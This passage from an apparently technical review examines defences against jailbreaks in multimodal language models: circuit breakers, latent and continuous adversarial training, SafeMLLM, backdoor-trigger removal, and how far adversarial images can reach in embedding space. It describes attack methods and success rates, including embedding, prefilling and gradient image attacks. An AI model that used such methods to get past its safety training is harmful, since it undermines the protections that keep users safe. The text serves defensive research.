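Their backdoor experiments used text triggers, but they come closer to the situation with images because the defender trains without the input that sets off the failure. They took five language models in which other researchers had planted a trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless responses, with and without perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The perturbations helped in all five models. For one model,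 the score with the trigger present was −6.95 at the start, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after training with perturbations.

SafeMLLM, a 2025 successor defence by Yin and colleagues, also alternates between attacking the model and updating it, but its attack adjusts inserted vectors instead of hidden states.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a method that works on hidden states without searching for a perturbation at all. It trains the model so that the internal states that normally accompany harmful text stop leading to harmful text. The procedure for a language model is as follows:

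1. Assemble a circuit-breaker set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write them.
2. Assemble a retain set of text that the model should go on handling as before. Theirs contained ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.
3. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives small trainable additions to its weights (LoRA adapters).
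4. Run a harmful example through both copies and compare their hidden states at layers 10 and 20. The rerouting loss pushes the trained copy's states away from the direction of the frozen copy's.
5. Run an example from the retain set through both copies. The retain loss keeps the two sets of states close together.
6. Update the adapters on the weighted sum of the two losses, and repeat.

If s is a harmful example and q an example from the retain set, the losses are

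L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(s), h′(s))) and L_retain = ‖h(q) − h′(q)‖₂,

where h gives the frozen copy's hidden states and h′ the trained copy's. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the frozen copy produces (3, 4) and the trained copy comes to produce (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the rerouting loss vanishes. The max stops training there, so it does not push the states on towards the opposite direction.

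During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls and the weight on the retain loss rises. At step t of T, the weights are α(1 − t/2T) and αt/2T, respectively. For Llama 3, with α = 10 and 150 steps, they start at 10 and 0 and both end at 5. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

When a model refuses well, a harmful request mostly produces the internal states of a refusal, and rerouting those would damage behaviour the developer wants to keep. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some examples and left only the harmful answers. The model then processes harmful text as it would if an attack had already got past the refusal.

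Circuit breaking, like LAT, works on hidden states and is intended to cover any input that leads to them. Its loss applies to the states themselves, whereas LAT perturbs the states and trains the output. Because circuit breaking doesn't specify an output, the resulting model may refuse or produce incoherent text.

Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defender has to cover a defined set of harmful outputs rather than every possible input. If they are right, this applies to images as much as to text, because an image that elicits a harmful answer must still produce the hidden states from which the model writes it. But the argument assumes that a given harmful answer always comes from similar states. An attacker with the trained model's weights can search for an input that produces the same answer through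 different states, and the training does not guarantee that no such input exists.

The developers' own tests covered ten conditions, including attacks on the embeddings and hidden states. These are some of the success rates before and after circuit breaking:

| Attack | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
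| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Steered hidden states | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

General ability hardly changed, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a sample of harmless real-world requests, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues also applied the method to a multimodal model and reported large gains in robustness to adversarial images.

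The embedding attacks on CAT and on circuit breakers were scored differently. Xhonneux and colleagues looked at whether the attack could make a CAT model begin a compliant answer, and unlimited embedding perturbations did so on every request. Zou and colleagues had a classifier judge the answer that the model went on to write. Circuit breakers' result for optimised input embeddings looks far better than CAT's, but a model with circuit breakers could begin "Sure, here is" and then produce nonsense, which would count as a failure in the first test and a success for the defence in the second.

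Measurements inside the model suggest that the mechanism works roughly as intended. When the researchers prefilled Llama 3's answer with the start of some harmful instructions, the hidden states of the two copies diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text of its own. There was little change at layer 5.

The defense does not cover all harmful outputs equally, though. Zou and colleagues split the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Defenders therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harm attackers will seek, even if they don't have to anticipate the kinds of attack.

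The same states can also be used to detect harmful output. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to check the model's activations at each token of the answer and stop generation when it classified them as harmful. Across five test conditions on Mistral, attacks succeeded on average 14.3% of the time with this monitor and 11.2% with rerouting, compared with 80.6% on the original model. The monitor's test was easier because the attacks did not try to evade it.

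## Which embeddings an image can produce

CAT, LAT and SafeMLLM all train a model on perturbations without checking that any image could cause them. An attacker who uses an image is limited to the reachable set, the vectors that permitted images can produce. How much the perturbed vectors overlap with this set depends on how much of the embedding space images can fill and on where image embeddings lie relative to word embeddings.

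The set also depends on which images are allowed. It is much larger for a user who can upload pure static than for one who has to keep the router photograph looking normal.

### Counting dimensions

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, an image becomes 576 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. An embedding attacker can set all 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 numbers independently, but the image has only 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values. The encoder and projector compute the embeddings as a smooth function of those values, and the output of a smooth function cannot vary in more independent directions than its input. Changing the image can therefore move the embeddings in at most 338,688 independent directions, about 14% of those available to an embedding attacker.

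The pixels limit the embeddings more than CLIP's output does, because CLIP outputs 1,024 numbers per patch (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Unseen Bias*), or 589,824 for the whole image, which is more than the number of colour values in the image. A single embedding can vary in up to a quarter of its 4,096 dimensions, compared with 14% for all the embeddings together, because the projector computes it from one patch's 1,024 features. A patch covers only 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 colour values, but CLIP mixes information between patches, so an attacker can also use pixels elsewhere in the photograph to change that embedding. Pixels used this way can't then be set freely to control the other embeddings.

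A randomly chosen stack of vectors is therefore almost certainly one that no image produces. An attacker who finds a harmful stack with an embedding attack will probably not find an image that produces exactly those embeddings.

An attacker doesn't need to match a particular stack of embeddings exactly. If the model complies for one harmful stack, it will usually comply for very similar ones, so the set of stacks that images can produce only has to enter one such region. Even if that set has fewer dimensions than the full space of stacks, it could still pass close to every point in the space, as a long, tightly coiled wire can in a room.

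An image also gives an attacker many values to adjust. Schwinn and colleagues broke refusals with about twenty adjustable embeddings or fewer, and twenty embeddings contain 81,920 numbers. An image has 338,688 adjustable values, about four times as many. If the embeddings had to move in a random direction to make the harmful answer more likely, and the pixels made use of all 338,688 dimensions, then on average 14% of that direction's squared length, or about 38% of its length, would lie along directions open to the pixels. An image attack would then lose some of the slope that an embedding attack can follow, but not all of it.

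The same arithmetic is more discouraging for a defender, because a random perturbation of all 576 embeddings would have, on average, at least 86% of its squared length in directions that no small pixel change can produce. Adversarial perturbations aren't random, but nothing in CAT or SafeMLLM steers them towards directions that small pixel changes can produce.

Ordinary photographs seem to use even less of the space. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong et al., 2026) clustered the image embeddings that enter LLaVA-1.5, using 10,000 pictures. About 40% of the embeddings were nearly the same whatever the picture showed. Deleting the largest group of these, about 30% of all the embeddings, raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting as many of the other embeddings lowered it to 50.1. An attacker who can edit embeddings directly can overwrite the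 nearly constant vectors with anything, but one who can only edit the image may not be able to change them much. An image optimised to change them might still behave differently from the photographs in this experiment.

### The encoder's Jacobian

Some directions in embedding space are much easier to reach than others, which the dimension count ignores. The encoder's Jacobian describes these differences. For a given image, it is a matrix with one row for each number the encoder outputs and one column for each colour value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that colour value changes slightly. For the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the matrix would have about 200 billion entries, so researchers compute its effect on chosen pixel changes instead of constructing the whole matrix.

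If f is the encoder, J_f(x) its Jacobian at image x, and δ a small pixel change, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J_f(x) · δ.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses this approximation to estimate how far small random noise moves a CLIP embedding. Extending the approximation to the language model's input requires multiplying by the projector's Jacobian as well, which is the fixed projector matrix W in the first LLaVA but varies with the image in LLaVA-1.5.

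All the pixel changes of one small L2 size form a sphere around the photograph, and the Jacobian turns that sphere into an ellipsoid around the photograph's embeddings. The ellipsoid is long in some directions and almost flat in others, and the Jacobian's singular values are the amounts of stretching. A pixel pattern with a large singular value moves the embeddings a long way even when it is faint. A pattern with a singular value near zero could be clearly visible on the router photograph, and the language model would still receive nearly the same vectors.

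An image attack works through the same matrix in reverse. If S is the score for the harmful answer and g the encoder and projector together, the gradient for the pixels is

∇ₓS = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ₑS,

where ∇ₑS is the gradient that an embedding attacker would follow. The transpose Jᵀ shrinks whatever part of that gradient lies along a flat direction of the ellipsoid. An embedding attack can therefore succeed quickly by moving in a direction along which an image attack makes almost no progress.

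Measurements suggest that CLIP is quite uneven in this respect. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, compared 26 image encoders by the effective rank of their Jacobians, which they define as

(Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²,

with σᵢ the singular values. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. If one is far larger than all the others, it is close to 1. CLIP ViT-L/14, a close relative of the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, scored 18.7. Barlow Twins, whose training explicitly discourages redundant outputs, scored 28.8, and the lowest score was 14.1.

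More than 19 directions may matter in CLIP, because Chung and Kim estimated the singular values by probing a limited number of random directions, and the score cannot exceed that number. They also measured the encoder's output, not the 576 projected embeddings. The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. On noise images, the encoders scored about 31 before training and about 18 after it, and every encoder's score fell. Training evidently concentrates an encoder's sensitivity in fewer directions. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) also reports a few dominant directions. In its experiments, 10,000 random pixel patterns that avoided them had consistently small effects on the embedding.

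The Jacobian approximates the encoder only near the image where it is computed. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* argues that random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than that of the original, so the Jacobian must change along the attacker's path. An attacker who takes hundreds of steps can therefore reach embeddings outside the ellipsoid predicted by the Jacobian at the original image.

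Optimising an image can move its embedding far from where it started. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts with a plain grey image plus faint noise and adjusts it for 500 steps to move its CLIP embedding towards that of a chosen photograph or sentence. With an ordinary encoder, the resulting image looks meaningless to people. The experiment matches one summary vector per image, which is much easier than matching 576 vectors, but it is still a good reason not to assume that images can only produce embeddings like those of natural photographs.

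### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, and researchers call the separation the modality gap. The term comes from work on CLIP and similar models, whose image and text networks share an output space. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) scales every embedding to length 1, averages the images and the texts separately, and measures the gap as the distance between the two averages:

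‖Δ‖₂ = ‖μ_image − μ_text‖₂.

CLIP's text embeddings never enter LLaVA, though, so the relevant gap for embedding-level defences is between the projected image embeddings and the language model's own word embeddings. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, measured this gap in current open models, focusing on Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They drew one image embedding and one text embedding from each of 200 examples. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between embeddings of the same kind and 0.02 between image and text embeddings. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the image and text embeddings were hardly more alike than random vectors. A linear classifier also separated the two kinds almost perfectly on unseen examples.

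The cosine also measures how far ordinary image embeddings lie outside the region that CAT covers. In most runs, CAT limits the movement of each word embedding *w* to a budget of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. An image embedding at an angle θ to *w* is at least ‖*w*‖ sin θ away from *w*, whatever its own length. With a cosine of 0.02, that minimum distance is 99.98% of the length of *w*. If *w* has average length, this is about ten times the 10% budget, and an image embedding would need a cosine of at least √(1 − 0.1²) = 0.995 to fall inside that budget. Even with the budget of 0.3 (30%) that CAT's settings list for two models, it would need a cosine of at least 0.954.

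Individual embeddings vary around these averages. Fan and colleagues found that the constant embeddings in LLaVA-1.5 include a large group far from text, while the other 60% lie nearer to the centre of the word embeddings. An embedding can be nearer to text in general without being near the right word. When they looked up the five word embeddings closest to each image embedding that covered a labelled object, the five included the object's name only about 2% of the time.

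Word embeddings may be the wrong comparison for image vectors. For 15 models, *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) searched for each image vector's closest matches among the hidden states of words in about 3 million captions, taken at eight depths of the language model. Image vectors at the input were most similar to word vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, which already reflect the surrounding sentence. An automated judge found that the closest matches described the picture for 68% of image vectors, averaged over layers and models, compared with 32% when word embeddings were used.

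A retraining experiment on LLaVA-1.5 also suggests that the language model's early layers do little for image vectors that the encoder has not already done. Fan and colleagues retrained the model with the image vectors skipping the first few layers and entering at layer 5. Its average benchmark score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original.

If image vectors resemble mid-layer text, hidden-state perturbations may be a better proxy for images than embedding perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, where the states of text are closer to those of images than word embeddings are. The advantage of hidden-state perturbations is only a conjecture, because the studies of image vectors measured similarity, not refusals. A perturbation budget around mid-layer text could still be far too small to include an image vector.

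*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 13 models that replaced all the projected image embeddings with random vectors of the same lengths. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard measures of similarity between image and text representations barely changed. The paper attributes most of the similarity to the language model's weights, which process both kinds of vector. A high score on such a measure is therefore poor evidence that image and text representations converge in the later layers. The *LatentLens* result is harder to explain this way, since random vectors would not have neighbours that describe the picture.

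The gap matters more because the language model appears to treat vectors from the two regions differently. Many models surround an image's embeddings with special tokens that mark them as an image. Hua and colleagues gave models a picture and an unrelated caption, swapped the markers, and asked what was in the image. The models still mostly described the picture, so they must recognise an image partly by its vectors. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) overwrote some of the image vectors in PaliGemma, a small open model, with the word embeddings most similar to them. Attention from other positions to the overwritten ones then rose substantially in early, middle and late layers.

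That experiment is relevant to SafeMLLM, which puts trainable vectors where an image would go. Yin and colleagues initialise those vectors from word embeddings, and the attack loss has no term that moves them towards the region image embeddings occupy, so they may stay outside that region. PaliGemma's response to word embeddings in image positions suggests that a model could handle such vectors differently from a real picture.

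### How the design changes the reachable set

The 14% ceiling is specific to LLaVA-1.5. The table repeats the count for models that connect the image to the language model in other ways. Its third column gives the average number of values available per embedding at the narrowest point in the design.

| Model | Connection | Values per embedding | Length of each embedding | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
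| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Two-layer network | 588 colour values | 4,096 | 14% |
| PaliGemma (3B) | Single matrix | 588 colour values | 2,048 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Two-layer network, merging four patches | 2,352 colour values | 3,584 | 66% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | Q-Former | 768 Q-Former outputs | 4,096 | 19% |
| Chameleon (7B) | Quantiser | Codebook entries only | 4,096 | 0% |

Qwen2.5-VL merges each two-by-two block of patches into one embedding, so four times as many pixels contribute to each embedding as with a single patch. This gives it a high limit on the number of embedding dimensions an image can control. In the 3-billion-parameter version, each embedding has 2,048 numbers and its block of patches has 2,352 colour values, so a defender can't rely on images having too few dimensions to produce a given embedding.

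#### Linear and multilayer projectors

A projector that is a single matrix confines image embeddings to a fixed, flat subspace. The first LLaVA mapped CLIP's 1,024 features per patch into a 4,096-dimensional space, so its image embeddings lay in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions, which can be computed from the projection matrix W. A defender could therefore restrict training perturbations to that subspace and avoid training on vectors outside it, which no image can produce. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer projector, whose possible outputs form a curved surface with no more than 1,024 dimensions, so a single subspace of that size need not contain every image's embeddings.

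The projector's nonlinearity seems to matter little for where image embeddings lie relative to text. Krojer and colleagues trained projectors between three frozen encoders and three frozen language models, and replacing a multilayer projector with a linear one barely changed how often the image vectors matched meaningful text. Projected vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, also matched text that described the picture, so a projector can evidently place images near related text even without language in the encoder's training. The location of the reachable set therefore depends on each trained projector, and a defender cannot infer it from the encoder alone.

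#### Q-Formers

A Q-Former is a small network with a fixed number of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from all the encoder's features, and the Q-Former outputs one vector per query, however many patches the image has. InstructBLIP's Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, and a final matrix maps each vector to the language model's width.

Any change an attacker makes to the picture has to pass through those 24,576 numbers, about a fourteenth of the number of pixel values in LLaVA-1.5. This greatly narrows the set of embeddings an image can produce, though 24,576 adjustable numbers may well be enough for an attack. SafeMLLM's eight front vectors are also closer in number to the 32 image vectors, a quarter as many instead of one seventy-second as in LLaVA-1.5. But compression alone doesn't determine where the 32 vectors lie, and a Q-Former's outputs could be as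 far from word embeddings as LLaVA's are.

#### Quantisers and vocabulary mixtures

A quantiser reduces the reachable set from a surface to a collection of separate points. Chameleon represents an image as 1,024 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries. This allows at most 8,192^1,024 stacks, or roughly 10^4,007, too many for a defender to check one by one. But each position can hold only one of 8,192 known vectors.

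Small pixel changes usually have no effect on these embeddings, but an embedding jumps when a change makes a different codebook entry the nearest one to a patch's vector. The Jacobian is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is why gradient attacks on such models approximate the rounding step. A poor approximation leads to vectors that the real tokenizer never produces. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found that images optimised through one such approximation succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the approximation in place and on none with the real tokenizer.

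Other designs mix vocabulary entries instead of choosing one. Krojer and colleagues mention models that build each image embedding as a weighted sum of the language model's word embeddings. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, every image embedding lies among the word embeddings, but it can still be farther from any of them than CAT's budget allows. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular word embeddings of equal length is 71% of that length away from each.

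Ovis 2.5 uses a separate visual vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that its image and text vectors changed at similar rates from layer to layer, whereas LLaVA-1.5's image vectors changed more slowly than its text vectors. If this holds for other models with a separate visual vocabulary, a defence that perturbs hidden states would act on image vectors that change through the network much as text vectors do, even though they start from different embeddings.

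#### Encoders tuned with the language model

CLIP was kept frozen in LLaVA, but Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was trained together with the language model for part of the process. Joint training doesn't change the dimension ceiling, which depends on the architecture, but it changes the encoder's Jacobian and can move the whole reachable set. If a defender trained refusals around image embeddings from an earlier checkpoint, the same photographs could produce different embeddings after joint training.

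Joint training doesn't necessarily close the modality gap. Hua and colleagues measured the gap in models including Qwen2.5-VL, which was jointly trained. Ordinary training requires only that the language model can use image embeddings, not that they coincide with word embeddings. Joint training does give a defender the chance to make the encoder itself less sensitive to adversarial pixel patterns.

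SafeMLLM gives up that chance by freezing the encoder, although it updates the projector along with the language model. Its adversarial vectors enter after the projector, so the projector receives no gradient from the refusal loss. The projector learns only from the harmless image questions that Yin and colleagues include to preserve usefulness. SafeMLLM can therefore shift the embeddings that images produce, but it never trains the projector to reduce the effect of an adversarial image.

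## Perturbation size, norm and position

An embedding perturbation in the right direction can still be far too small or far too large to stand in for an image attack. The attacker's limit applies to pixel changes, such as 8/255 per colour value, while a defence like CAT limits the size of the perturbation in embedding space. No fixed factor converts one limit to the other, because the change in the embeddings depends on the encoder, the photograph and the pattern of pixel changes.

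### From a pixel budget to an embedding budget

If each of an image's *n* colour values changes by at most ε, the L2 norm of the whole change is at most ε√*n*. An input image for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 colour values, so √*n* is about 582. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 permits an L2 change of up to about 18.3, and 32/255 permits up to about 73. If the colour values can change by any amount within that scale, the maximum L2 change is about 582, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

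Changing a single value by 8/255 uses the same L-infinity budget but gives an L2 norm of only 0.031. An L-infinity budget therefore helps the attacker far more if the encoder responds to faint patterns spread across the whole image than if it responds to isolated pixels.

How far the embeddings move depends on how much the encoder and projector stretch the attacker's pattern. Suppose they leave its size unchanged, so the 576 embeddings together move by 18.3. Each embedding moves by 18.3/√576, or 0.76, if the movement is spread evenly, but if it all falls on one embedding, that one moves by 18.3. With a stretching factor of 10, these figures become 7.6 and 183. Because CAT limits each embedding separately, a defender would need very different budgets for these cases, even though the pixel budget is the same.

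### A two-axis example

An encoder might map two pixel values to two embedding coordinates, multiplying changes along the first axis by 10 and those along the second by 0.1. With a pixel L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could move the embedding by up to 5 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. The reachable embeddings would fill a thin ellipse.

A defender who trains within a ball of radius 1 covers only a fifth of the attacker's range along the first axis, but twenty times the attacker's range along the second. The ball covers about a quarter of the ellipse, and only 6% of the ball is reachable. A ball of radius 5 contains the whole ellipse, but 99% of the ball is unreachable. The defender would mostly be training the model to refuse at points that no permitted image can produce. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that larger perturbation budgets make models less useful.

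The mismatch grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With nine flat axes instead of one, the reachable share of the radius-5 ball would fall from one part in 100 to one part in 10^18. But the training attack doesn't sample the ball evenly. It follows the gradient towards the language model's weak points, so the most effort is wasted on a large ball when those points lie along the flat axes.

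A budget with the shape of the ellipse would fit exactly. In the example, the defender would require

(δ₁/10)² + (δ₂/0.1)² ≤ 0.5².

For a real encoder, this would mean working with the Jacobian at each training photograph, which would lose some of the speed that makes embedding attacks attractive. The result would also hold only for small changes to that photograph. Casper and colleagues tried an adjustment that takes less computation, and it made no clear difference. But that adjustment was based on each neuron's normal variation, not its sensitivity to pixels, so it doesn't rule out a budget based on the Jacobian.

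*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives a theoretical analysis of the radius for text, using a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The paper proves an upper bound on the model's error under attack that falls as the training radius grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small. The paper therefore adds a penalty on the variance of those singular values to continuous adversarial training (CAT), and reports a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models.

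In the simplified transformer, the embedding matrix acts like the encoder in the two-axis example, because it stretches some input changes more than others. The penalty makes the matrix's singular values more equal, which brings the ellipse closer to a ball and may be part of why the penalty helps. But photographs don't pass through the word-embedding matrix, so the penalty doesn't even out the stretching in an image encoder.

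### Measurements of encoder sensitivity

Most published figures for encoder sensitivity describe a single stage between the pixels and the language model. The first stage is preprocessing, which subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) notes that CLIP divides by between 0.26 and 0.28, while the common Inception convention divides by 0.5. A change of 8/255 in a green value therefore enters CLIP as 0.12, compared with 0.063 under Inception's convention. If each value in a LLaVA-1.5 image can change by up to 8/255, preprocessing increases the largest possible L2 change from 18.3 to about 68.

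The same paper calculates that, for the same network, CLIP's preprocessing makes the upper limit on pixel sensitivity 1.91 times as high as Inception's does. The actual difference could be smaller, because a network can learn weights that offset the preprocessing it was trained with.

*VEAttack* (2025) gives a norm of 1.23 for the matrix that computes the values attention passes between patches in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. If this is the largest singular value, the matrix can stretch a vector by at most 23%. Over 24 layers, stretches by a factor of 1.23 would multiply to 144. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, which raises the worst case per layer to 2.23 and the product to about 230 million. A real perturbation is unlikely to meet the worst case at every layer, so such a product is useless for setting a training budget.

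*Off the Rails* (2026), which concerns attacks on driving models, treats the encoder as a whole and defines its sensitivity as the smallest constant L for which

‖E(*x* + δ) − E(*x*)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖∞

holds for every pair of images. Here E is the encoder, and the left side is the L2 norm over all its features. The paper argues that a budget of 8/255 can move the features by orders of magnitude more than the size of the pixel change, but gives no measured value for L. Part of that apparent amplification comes from the choice of norms. An encoder that simply copied a LLaVA-1.5 image would have L = 582, because the left side adds up all the changes and the right side counts only the largest.

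Measuring sensitivity with random noise has the opposite fault of underestimating how far an attack can move the embeddings. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* explains that an attack searches for the pixel changes the encoder responds to most, whereas random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. If an encoder responded equally to 19 independent pixel patterns (roughly Chung and Kim's score for CLIP) and ignored everything else, an attack would move the embeddings about 130 times as far as typical random noise of the same L2 size. An embedding budget based on noisy photographs would then be far too small.

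A more direct method would be to run PGD on a sample of photographs within the pixel budget and record how far each embedding moves. The attack should be optimized for harmful answers as well as large movements, since the most damaging change need not be the largest. The distances would be lower bounds, because PGD can miss larger movements, but they would be measured on the model the defender intends to protect.

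### How long image and word embeddings are

The same movement is also a larger relative change for a short vector than for a long one. Li and colleagues measured embeddings in four open models, using 1,000 examples from three image benchmarks. The table gives the average L2 length (with standard deviation) of the image embeddings after the projector, and the average length of the word embeddings. The last column shows how small a CAT budget of 10% of the average word embedding's length would be relative to the length of an image embedding.

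| Model | Image embeddings | Word embeddings | Ratio | 10% word budget, as a share of image length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 | 0.15% |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 | 1.7% |

Given these lengths, image embeddings are much farther outside CAT's training region than the ten budgets that the modality gap alone implies. In LLaVA-1.5, an image embedding of average length is at least 38.9 away from a word embedding of average length, whatever the angle between them. A 10% budget moves the word embedding by 0.108, so CAT would need a budget about 360 times as large to reach the image embedding.

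An embedding's length also affects how much a perturbation does inside the language model. The models that Li and colleagues studied normalise each vector before every attention and feed-forward step. A common form of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling a vector does not change what the step receives. A perturbation then acts mainly by changing the vector's direction. A perpendicular perturbation of length 0.108 turns a word embedding of length 1.08 by 5.7 degrees, but an image embedding of length 40 by only 0.15 degrees. The image embedding would need a perturbation of length about 4 to turn by 5.7 degrees.

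A budget set as a fraction of each vector's length is therefore easier to carry over from words to images than a fixed distance. It still isn't exact, because the model adds the result of each step to the unnormalised vector, so long vectors change direction more slowly. This would explain why LLaVA-1.5's image vectors change more slowly than its text vectors. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference in models with shorter image embeddings.

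Averages can mislead here too. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some image embeddings must be far longer than 40. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that a few vectors inside language models are extremely long, and that the longest belong to images or other non-text inputs. The median is much lower, and a defender could use it to keep a few very long vectors from determining the budget for all the others. The paper also found that lengths increased during training in a model built on Vicuna-v1.5, so a budget fixed at the start may be too small by the end.

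Fan and colleagues found that the image embeddings that carry content have lengths similar to those of vectors in the language model's middle layers. For defences that perturb hidden states, a budget sized for middle-layer text may therefore be closer to the right scale for images than one sized for word embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, tuned their budgets on text.

Developers can also change the length of image embeddings. Li and colleagues added a normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's projector to shorten them to the length of word embeddings, and the model's benchmark results improved. A perturbation 10% as long as the original image embeddings would be almost four times as long as the image embeddings in the modified model.

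### How many embeddings, and where

CAT and LAT usually perturb the token positions of the request the model has to refuse. An image leaves those positions unchanged at the input and adds new ones, 576 in LLaVA-1.5.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how an attacker's control grows with the number of positions. The attack changed the vectors of the first *a* tokens to make a model continue with an exact text chosen in advance. The longest text it could force followed

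t_max = κ · *f* · *a* / *n*,

where *f* is the fraction of each vector's dimensions under the attacker's control, *n* is the number of different prompts and target texts that one perturbation must serve, and κ is a constant for each model. In a model with 70 million parameters, a single vector controlled about 24 output tokens. An attacker who could only substitute real tokens needed about eight of them to control one output token.

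Fort's law allows a rough comparison between an image and the perturbations used in training. Image changes in LLaVA-1.5 can reach at most 14% of the embedding dimensions, so an image is equivalent to *f* · *a* = 0.14 × 576, or about 81 fully controlled vectors. SafeMLLM's training attack controls 16. By this count, an image attacker could have about five times as much control, even after allowing for the encoder. The comparison is loose because the law accounts for the number of dimensions but not distance, and the largest model in the experiments behind it had 2.8 billion parameters. An attacker also doesn't need to dictate hundreds of exact words just to get past a refusal.

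Training on fewer vectors than the attacker has may be enough, if the quadratic rule for text suffixes extends to images. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that the success of suffix attacks rises with √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length used in training. If the same ratio applied to images, training on 24 vectors would protect LLaVA-1.5's 576 embeddings as well as training on 8 would protect 64. But the result concerns real tokens placed after the request, so it would need to be tested on image embeddings before anyone relied on it there.

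The order of the photograph and the request matters because each position in a language model draws only on itself and earlier positions. If the photograph comes first, its vectors can alter the hidden states of every word in the request. If it comes last, it cannot alter them, but the request can influence how the model processes the photograph. The answer can draw on both in either case.

Hidden-state training has one advantage over CAT. A photograph placed before the request shifts the request's hidden states. LAT perturbs those same states, so it could imitate some of the photograph's effect without any image positions. It cannot imitate the rest, because the model also draws directly on the image positions when it answers, and a text-only training example has none.

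SafeMLLM adds positions, but Yin and colleagues assume that the image always comes first. Krojer and colleagues describe that order as standard, but Fort mentions models that insert image vectors between text vectors. A user may also send an image several turns into a conversation, or long before the harmful request.

Placing the attacked vectors further from the target text seems to weaken the attack only slightly. In Fort's 70-million-parameter model, a gap of up to 100 tokens had no noticeable effect, and beyond that the attack's strength declined only logarithmically. With a gap of about 1,000 tokens, changing the first vector alone could still determine about eight output tokens.

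### Small changes and free replacement

Different image attacks call for different training perturbations. An attacker who alters the router photograph by at most 8/255 starts from that photograph's embeddings and moves them as far as the encoder allows. The closest training perturbation would be a limited change to the embeddings of a real photograph, placed beside the harmful request. CAT limits its changes but applies them to the embeddings of words, while SafeMLLM puts vectors where the photograph would go but sets no explicit limit on how far they move.

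An attacker who may upload any picture isn't tied to an original photograph and can replace all 576 embeddings with any set that the encoder and projector can produce. SafeMLLM's free vectors match this attack better than a small ball around a photograph would. In practice, the step size and the number of steps limit how far these vectors move. If the search stops early, they may still be close in length and direction to the word embeddings they started from.

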